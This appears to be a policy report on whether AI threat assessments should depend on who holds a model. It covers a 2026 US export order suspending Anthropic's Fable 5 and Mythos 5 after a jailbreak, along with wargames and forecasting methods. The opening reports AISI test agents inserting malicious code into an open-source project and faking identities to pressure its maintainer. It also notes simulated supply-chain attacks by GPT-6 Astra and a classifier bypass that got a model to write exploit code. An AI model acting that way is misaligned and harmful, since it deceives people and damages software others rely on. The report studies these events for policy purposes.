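A capability can cause accidents even when its holder is not hostile. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, described an incident in the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own routine tests that summer. AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving the code. The holder was a government body that exists to make AI safer, so its intent was benign. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, though only in simulations.

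To illustrate how much theft and accidents could change the comparison, suppose an ally and a rival hold the same model. Besides the risk from the holder's own intent, each case carries an illustrative 0.1 chance that a thief misuses the model and a 0.1 chance of a serious accident.

| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | 10 |
| Intent | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Singer's product | 0.5 | 5 |
| Intent plus theft and accident | 0.25 | 0.7 |
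| Adjusted score | 2.5 | 7 |

On intent alone the rival is ten times as threatening as the ally. With theft and accidents included, it is less than three times as threatening. (Adding the chances slightly overstates both scores, because more than one of these things could happen to the same model. If they are independent, the scores are about 2.3 and 6.)

The rival still scores 4.5 points higher than the ally in the table, so keeping the model away from the rival is just as valuable as before. But four-fifths of the ally's score now comes from theft and accidents, which friendly relations do nothing to prevent. An emergency law that applied to any score above 2 would cover the ally if the government used the adjusted score, but not if it looked only at intent. The sensible measures for the ally would still differ from those for the rival. The ally would need better security and more testing,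 while the right measure for the rival might be to deny it access.

The result depends heavily on the chances assigned to theft and accidents. If each were 0.01, the scores would be 0.7 and 5.2, and the rival would again be more than seven times as threatening. Much of the disagreement about whether the holder matters is therefore about how well anyone can secure and control a frontier model.

### When anyone can be the holder

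Singer's formula needs somebody whose intent a government can estimate. After an open release there is no such person. Suppose each user who downloads a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with it. With n users acting independently, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If one user in a million would use a model to cause harm, the chance of having at least one such user is about 10% among 100,000 users, 63% among a million, and almost 100% among ten million. The typical user is harmless in all three cases, but as the number of users grows, the threat depends less on anyone's intent and more on what the model can do.

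Even when anyone can download a large model, running it still requires expensive computers, and many people with bad intentions lack the skill to get much out of it. Defenders can download it too. But a government can no longer let one group use the model and stop another.

A public online service is an intermediate case. The company usually doesn't know who its customers are, but it can see what an account has asked for and close the account. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Retaining data helps identify a dangerous holder only after they have started using the model.

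Export law can make this problem worse. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, US export rules exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. A developer that publishes its weights might therefore avoid a control that applies to a competitor that keeps its weights on its own servers.

### How voters judge a nuclear programme

Good experimental evidence shows that people judge the same capability differently depending on who holds it, although this evidence concerns nuclear weapons rather than AI. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, included experiments in opinion polls in the US and Britain. Respondents read about an imaginary country that was close to developing nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly assigned them to read that it was a democracy or that it was not, then asked whether they would support a military strike. Since the scenarios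 were otherwise identical, any systematic difference in support had to come from the type of government.

In a survey of 1,271 Americans, describing a country as a democracy lowered support for striking it by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. This seems to be mainly because respondents found a democracy less threatening and thought attacking one was more immoral. Their expectations about the cost of a strike, or its chances of failing, mattered less.

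*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* later repeated the test with about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies. Its imaginary country was never an ally or a major trading partner, so respondents had no explicit reason to treat it as a friend. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the type of government had no effect.

| Respondents' country | Change in support for a strike on a democracy | p-value |
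|---|---|---|
| Israel | −0.33 | below 0.01 |
| Germany | −0.24 | below 0.01 |
| United States | −0.24 | below 0.01 |
| Brazil | −0.21 | below 0.01 |
| Japan | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Nigeria | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| India | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| All seven | −0.18 | below 0.01 |

The average effect is real but modest, at less than half the size of the original and about an eighth of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers vary. There was no sign of the effect in India. This may be partly because people who cared more about democratic norms reacted more strongly to the word "democracy", and Indian respondents had the lowest average support for those norms.

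Brian Rathbun, Christopher Parker and Caleb Pomeroy argued in 2025 that the word "democracy" makes Americans picture a mostly white country, and that race, rather than democracy itself, lowers their support for war. Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed the evidence in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* and disagreed. When an earlier survey asked people to describe the imaginary country in their own words, none of the answers they coded mentioned skin colour. In the critics' own experiments, respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country, and democracy still reduced support for war when the scenario specified race. Tomz and Weeks were defending their own finding, though most of the data they used came from their critics.

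Applying these findings to AI requires an inference, because AI models differ from warheads and voters differ from ministers. The public would probably be slightly more willing to accept an emergency declared over an autocracy's model than over a democracy's. The experiments can't show whether the public would be right to make that distinction. They do suggest that a law exempting "democratic" holders would seem more natural in Israel or Germany than in India.

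### Defenders, patches and rival models

A capability can become more or less dangerous even when the same people hold it, depending, for example, on whether defenders get it first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, so that people who maintain important software could find its flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

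A head start helps defenders more when they can repair flaws quickly. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and maintainers fix 10 a day. If attackers and defenders receive the model together, attackers begin with 1,000 flaws to exploit. If defenders get it 60 days earlier, 400 remain when attackers receive it, or none if maintainers fix 20 a day. But an intruder may need only one flaw, so going from 1,000 to 400 could help much less than going from 400 to zero. Users also have to install the repairs, which many had not done before the WannaCry attack.

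Singer's formula measures the threat a holder poses, but a government considering a restriction needs to know how much of that threat it would remove, which depends on whether another model can do the same thing. If the restricted model has a capability of 10 and the best substitute has 9, denying the first to a rival with an intent of 0.5 reduces the threat only from 5 to 4.5, because the rival can switch. If the substitute is still six months away, the restriction delays the rival's access to a similar capability by six months.

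Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks that includes some of this context. It would score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can learn the technique

None of these criteria refers to the attacker's nationality or allegiance, so they would give a government some idea of how urgently to act before it knew who was involved. The scale is still a draft, and the companies that wrote it have an interest in keeping their models running, so a regulator would want its own testers to do the scoring.

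### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to control two AI models by restricting who could use them. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and both used the same underlying model. Anthropic already treated holders differently, giving the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, and the public Fable 5, with much stronger ones.

Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic made them block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, AISI and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of dangerous abilities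 at once. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

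At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the US, could have access to Fable or Mythos, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The bypass concerned Fable, but the order also covered Mythos, whose few users Anthropic had chosen as trusted partners. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

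The letter mentioned a general danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. It did not tell Anthropic what the officials had found or why they thought it was serious.

The order banned only foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone worldwide. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, explained that people register with an email address, aren't asked for their citizenship, and can disguise their location with ordinary software. An American could also query the model and forward the answers abroad. Blocking foreign locations would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the US.

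### Two accounts of the bypass

The government's side came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a serious jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

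Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It warned that if the government recalled models for narrow jailbreaks like this one, nearly all new releases would stop, since no developer can prevent every such jailbreak.

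Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no new capability. A Chinese intelligence officer could have used a Chinese model instead, so the bypass would have added almost no threat even if the officer's intent was very hostile.

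Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. One researcher who had reviewed the findings said "normal defenders" would ask an AI such questions. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

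Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, defended the order before Congress in July. After a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that the order came from a phone call. He credited the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The government may have reasonably feared that a narrow bypass would lead to a wider one, or had secret evidence that a wider one already existed. But the evidence outsiders have seen better supports Anthropic's account.

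### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department uses these letters fairly regularly for computer chips bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

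The letter was also much broader than one of the rules it cited, which covers military intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain which of these uses the models helped with, or why the rule justified keeping Fable from a Canadian teacher, for example. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

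The deeper legal problem was whether using a model counts as an export at all. Sending the weights abroad probably does. Under the "deemed export" rule, so does releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US, which could cover foreign employees who work directly with the weights. But an ordinary user sends questions over the internet and gets answers, without ever receiving the weights.

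The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this probably doesn't count as a release. Regulators said in 2016 that technology is not released just because someone could access it, and they have treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that distillation lets a user reconstruct a model from its answers. But the essay makes a good comparison with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes the finished program.

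Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but blocking every answer to every foreigner would require showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

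There is a case for the order. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. This supports controlling the models in some way, but it doesn't settle whether chatting with one is an export.

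Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked who would decide to restore access and by what criteria. Kessler later said that the department can send this kind of letter without formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a cloud-based model is not a release.

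### From a worldwide shutdown to a list

The government retreated in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations, but Fable remained unavailable. The more dangerous version of the model came back first because it had few holders and the government had approved each one.

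OpenAI similarly limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable's users could return the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic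 to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*).

### What the order shows about controlling holders

The government said it feared military intelligence users in a few countries. The order covered all foreigners because officials could not otherwise be sure of keeping the models from those users. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so the shutdown covered Americans too. Each expansion cut off more people who posed no particular threat, so a false alarm would do more harm. Axios reported that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered from the loss. The order treated a British hospital the same as Russian military intelligence, although Britain is the friend in Wendt's example whose 500 weapons cause no alarm.

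The list of 26 June distinguished between holders much better, because Anthropic already knew which organisations used Mythos and officials could examine them one at a time. That may work for a few hundred users of a highly dangerous model, but it would not work for a service that Anthropic described as reaching hundreds of millions of people unless the company had checked identities before the emergency began.

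A legislature could require identity checks for only the riskiest functions. People might have to prove who they are to get help finding flaws in network software, but not to get a recipe. An emergency order could then suspend some or all of the first group's access without affecting the second group. The checks would reduce the problem but not solve it, because criminals would use stolen identities and honest researchers would lose some privacy.

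The remedy that satisfied the government had little to do with who was using Fable. By 30 June Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique for all users, whatever their nationality, but it was no better at identifying foreign users than it had been on 12 June. An order to fix that one behaviour within a few days, or to suspend Fable's help with code analysis until it was fixed, would have addressed the reported danger more directly. Sacks says the government did ask for a fix first. A published rule on how serious a bypass must be to require a fix, and how long the developer has to make it, would have made it easier to tell whether Anthropic's refusal was reasonable.

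Rozenshtein warned that keeping foreign staff away from a model could exclude some of the researchers the company needs to fix it. An emergency law that restricts who may have access should at least exempt people working on the fix, under supervision if necessary.

The order distinguished among developers as well as users. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar export controls to models with comparable cyber abilities, and Anthropic was already fighting its Pentagon blacklisting in court. Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This looks bad, although Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since GPT-5.6 was also limited. A rule covering every model able to reproduce the Amazon findings would have been fairer, but according to Anthropic's own tests, it would have applied to at least eight others, including a Chinese model that Lutnick could not have restricted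 by letter.

Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Foreign governments have learned about those tools too, and the R Street Institute expects some of them to build their own models or look for other suppliers. If they do, more states will hold frontier capabilities that Washington can't switch off.

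## Whether perceived threat can be assessed in advance

The R Street Institute predicts that some governments will respond to the Anthropic order by building their own models. This is a forecast of what other states will fear, and a perceived-threat trigger depends on many such forecasts. A minister who wants to restrict a foreign model needs to know whether allies will see the same danger, and one who lets a British company train a very powerful model needs to know whether a rival will treat it as a threat. If nobody can forecast these reactions, legislators will struggle to write sensible conditions into law in advance.

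### Forecasting fear and judging danger

To forecast what a state will feel threatened by, an analyst studies its leaders, history and past reactions. Judging whether the state would be right to feel threatened is a different task, which requires studying the capability, its holder and the state's own defences. Singer's formula of capability times intent leaves out those defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) instead treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. By that formula, two countries facing the same hackers using the same AI model face different levels of risk if only one has patched its hospitals' computers.

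The right response depends on whether a state's leaders feel threatened and whether the state is actually in danger. Leaders who feel threatened when there is no danger need reassurance, such as an inspection, while those who don't recognize a real danger need a warning.

A forecast that a government will feel threatened is also much easier to check than a forecast of an attack. Within a year or so, the government has either reacted or not. But if it shuts down a model and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the shutdown prevented one.

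Five methods are available:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Stories that differ in chosen details, which respondents receive at random | How much each detail changes the average answer | The respondents are rarely the people who will decide |
| Wargame | A crisis story and people playing officials | The options they consider and the facts they ask for | There are few runs, and another story might produce other choices |
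| Expert forecast | A precise question with a deadline | A probability | New capabilities have no track record |
| Warning indicators | A list of events to watch for | A higher or lower probability | Watchers tend to find what they expect |
| Declared red lines | Speeches, laws and military doctrine | Acts the state says it won't tolerate | States bluff, and they keep the lines vague |

Surveys, wargames and red lines mostly give evidence about fear. Forecasts and indicators can help with either task, as long as the question specifies which one.

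### What surveys can measure

A survey experiment on AI would give each respondent a short scenario and vary the capability, who holds it and the context between respondents. Three capabilities, three holders and two contexts would make 18 versions. Tomz and Weeks built their nuclear experiments the same way.

A survey that compares two versions of a story needs roughly 1,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average in the seven-country repeat of those experiments. Pollsters can easily find 2,000 voters, but no country has enough cabinet ministers to run the same survey on them.

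The closest existing survey on AI, reported in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, had only 42 participants. They came from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic. About half of them first read a crisis story in which they were the US president. In the story, China's AI had begun rapidly improving itself, and within days or weeks China would give it control of the country's systems, including military ones. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike and did not expect more reliable intelligence in time. Participants said whether they would authorise the strike.

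Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China in the next 100 years:

| | Did not read the story | Read the story |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

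The story raised the estimates by about seven points on average, and a combined test of all four questions gave a p-value of 0.040. Perhaps imagining a crisis made people think leaders would see the need for agreements. But a dramatic story might raise people's estimates of almost anything, including war, and the results can't rule this out because all four questions were about cooperation.

Thirty-eight percent of those who read the story authorised the strike. If 21 people read it, eight authorised the strike, and the true figure for similar readers could be from about 20% to 60%. Nobody read a version in which the advisers disagreed or the AI belonged to an ally, so the result can't show which detail alarmed people. A survey of this kind is cheap to run, and a government could repeat it with officials and several versions of the story.

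In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (2025), Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) put national security decision-makers from across the United States through a simulated crisis and varied the part AI played in it. According to VCU's Wilder School, where Whyte works, participants were more hesitant and doubted their own abilities more when AI ran the entire attack than when human hackers ran it, with or without AI's help. The size of the effect depended on their training. The caution disappeared among participants who thought AI could fully replace their own professional work, and education did less to steer them towards prudent decisions.

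Whyte's later article, "Bolts from the blue", used two large simulations with military and policy professionals to compare crises with no AI, with AI as an aid to decisions and with AI that had authority to make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School's summary, participants in the last case hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When AI was only an aid, they behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis.

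These results suggest that a more alarming attack does not necessarily bring a faster response. Officials may be slowest to use an emergency power when the attacker is a fully autonomous AI, the case many people want the power for.

Other evidence points towards more aggression. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. The results may differ because Whyte's professionals had to act while they were still working out what was happening, whereas Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's participants already knew who had died and what had killed them. If so, AI makes officials more cautious before they know the cause and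 less forgiving afterwards, though no experiment has tested this directly.

### Officials in simulated crises

RAND had run 52 wargames on AI crises by October 2025, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 hours of play, according to RAND's Girven. In a typical two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers. They respond to a crisis, receive a week's worth of fictional news and respond again.

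Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of a scenario with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government principals or staff. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was an AI that had escaped control, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

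The same 26 deaths could lead a state to confront China or to ask for China's help, and the players thought these responses were incompatible. So a forecaster has to predict both whether the state will feel threatened by AI-enabled hacking and whom it will blame.

In another RAND scenario, players learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found over six runs that players' advice depended on their beliefs about the technology. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. A survey with only the question "How threatening is China's programme?" could miss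 this difference, because two people could give the same score and recommend opposite policies.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes a different crisis, used in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who were exploiting FlowGPT, a model whose developer their own government had funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset, so it mattered here too who held the model, even though the holder was friendly. The players also spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis at all, and they wanted to agree in advance on thresholds for what counts as one.

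Wargames are good at finding the facts on which a government's reaction depends, but much worse at giving probabilities. RAND's reports on these exercises describe themes in the discussion and don't count how many players favoured each option. The organisers also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs. Many players came because they already worked on AI, so a real cabinet might be less worried, or might take longer to understand the problem. More players and more runs would help with some of these problems. RAND's exercises on an AI-generated virus involved 119 people over ten runs (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

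Finding someone to play the adversary is especially hard. In *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, members of Congress defended US ports and railways during a Taiwan crisis. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the adversary. The organisers thought it mimicked Beijing effectively. But such an agent learns from what China has already written and done, so it will probably be weakest at predicting how China would react to a new capability.

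An AI also played Russia in *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an Arctic defence game from NSI, a security institute at George Mason University. Because no real Russian adversaries were in the room, NATO defence attachés and outside experts on Russia assessed whether the AI behaved plausibly. If they share a mistaken view of Russia, an AI that makes the same mistake will look realistic to them.

### Indicators and declared red lines

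A warning indicator is useful only if it is more common when the event is coming than when it isn't. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, that a state will restrict a certain foreign model this year. The state then summons the developer's executives. If a summons is four times as likely when a restriction is coming as when it isn't, the odds become even and the chance rises to 50%. If the state summons foreign executives every month, the forecast should barely change.

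CSIS wants US intelligence agencies to keep extensive lists of indicators of how adversaries adopt AI. The people who watch for these indicators need some freedom to question the lists. In 1981 the Soviet Union began Operation RYAN, in which intelligence officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government offices or unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, his colleagues reported ones they did not believe in.

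Declared red lines are easier to collect but not much more reliable. President Obama said in August 2012 that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line for him. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the US negotiated the removal of Syria's declared stockpile instead of attacking. A forecaster who took the statement literally would have expected a strike. Red lines for AI are even vaguer, which was the main objection to MAIM.

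### How well people have judged threats before

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people see other actors' behaviour as more centralised, coordinated and deliberate than it is. An American official could easily make this mistake with AI, taking a Chinese company's open release for a move by Beijing when it was only a commercial decision. Chivvis and Kavanagh saw a version of the problem when they gave technology and regional experts a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Once the experts heard that China might have put an AI in charge of some decisions, they found it very hard to interpret China's intentions, because an aggressive move could have been a deliberate choice or a malfunction.

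Leaders and their intelligence agencies also look at different evidence. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and developed the argument in her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She studied how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union. She found that leaders rely on vivid information, such as personal meetings, while analysts concentrate on factors such as military capability. Leaders often ignore their own experts' assessments, according to a *Princeton Alumni Weekly* Q&A with her.

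Vivid evidence is sometimes better than the analysts' evidence and sometimes much worse. Meeting Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade Reagan, correctly, that Soviet aims were changing. Neville Chamberlain's first meeting with Hitler, in 1938, gave him the mistaken impression that Hitler would keep his word.

A forecaster therefore needs to know who will make the decision. If the prime minister will decide, even an accurate summary of the intelligence agencies' views may not predict what Britain will do. A leader who has watched a model break into a network may also be more frightened than one who has read the same result in a table, though Yarhi-Milo did not study AI.

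Analysts can be very accurate when they make precise forecasts. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit with what later happened. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* contrasts this with much worse results in earlier research. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. They were more underconfident about harder forecasts and those that mattered more to policy.

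Underconfidence is easy to correct. If events that analysts rate at 75% happen 90% of the time, a reader can treat 75% as 90%. Mandel and Barnes found that this kind of correction helped a great deal. But a government has to track how often its analysts' forecasts come true to know which way to correct them. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock complain that intelligence training teaches analysts to avoid overconfidence but almost ignores underconfidence, so it may make underconfident analysts even less confident.

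People without secret information can also forecast well. In a forecasting competition run by the US intelligence agencies' research body, members of the Good Judgment Project were exceptionally well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* recounts that they partly credited training and teamwork. But these volunteers and the Canadian analysts mostly forecast familiar kinds of events, such as elections and conflicts. A state's reaction to the first model of its kind is harder to forecast because there are few earlier cases to learn from.

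### Iraq in 2003 and Able Archer in 1983

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The US and Britain invaded the following March. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In explaining why the US government paid for research into better methods, *Individuals vs. BARD* notes that American politicians of both parties condemned the intelligence reports as analytically inadequate.

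Before the 2003 invasion, intelligence analysts knew that Iraq had once had weapons of mass destruction and had hidden them from inspectors, so a lack of evidence could look like successful hiding. Saddam Hussein also stayed somewhat ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran. Robert Jervis, who later studied the intelligence failure, thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. Less certainty could still have mattered, because many governments might accept a war at a 90% chance of danger that they would reject at 50%.

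In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. NATO had no intention of attacking. Signals intelligence showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army went on an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, according to documents at the National Security Archive, a research organisation at George Washington University. Leonard Perroots, the American general who oversaw the exercise, decided not to escalate. If he had read the alert as preparation for an attack and raised his own forces' readiness, Soviet commanders would have had more reason to believe that NATO was about to strike.

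American analysts later disagreed about how frightened the Soviet leaders had been. A CIA review in 1984 played down the danger, but in 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the US "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" (National Security Archive, 2015). Historians still disagree, and some doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack.

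The US and Britain misjudged the danger from Iraq. If the 1990 report is right, the CIA misjudged how afraid the Soviet Union was during Able Archer. The CIA needed to know how an ordinary exercise looked from Moscow, and a better estimate of Soviet weapons would not have helped. A government that holds a frontier model should likewise ask how its own tests look to others. If a training run it considers routine coincided with a diplomatic crisis, a rival might mistake it for the start of an intelligence recursion.

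### Planning without ranking the risks

Forecasting may be too unreliable for the rarest and worst cases. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments should spend less effort ranking AI risks by likelihood and more on working out what they would need to be able to do in a crisis. Britain put pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year.

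Their method begins with four classes of threat: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features. In the cyber class these are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three such features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the team looks for one scenario to fit each. The aim is variety, so a scenario does not have to be likely. (Four classes should produce 32 scenarios, but the paper gives totals of 28 and 29 in different places.)

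A government capability in this method is an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters consider each capability in each scenario and ask three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

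They also score the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects from one to three. A government can then apply any rule it chooses. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in every scenario where it applies, is at least partly effective and avoids the worst side effects. A stricter rule counts only capabilities that change the course of the crisis.

The team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passed in 32%, the highest share. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. The raters thought a government could reliably improvise only one of the 13.

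If the team had chosen the 13 capabilities at random, they would have had only a one-in-five chance of including the most useful of the 65. The raters had also built the scenarios, and nobody has tested their answers against a real crisis. So the rankings are weak evidence, as Mengesha and colleagues say. The pilot does show that a small team can carry out the method and that it produces disagreements specific enough to argue about. A complete matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells, and several experts would have to rate each one.

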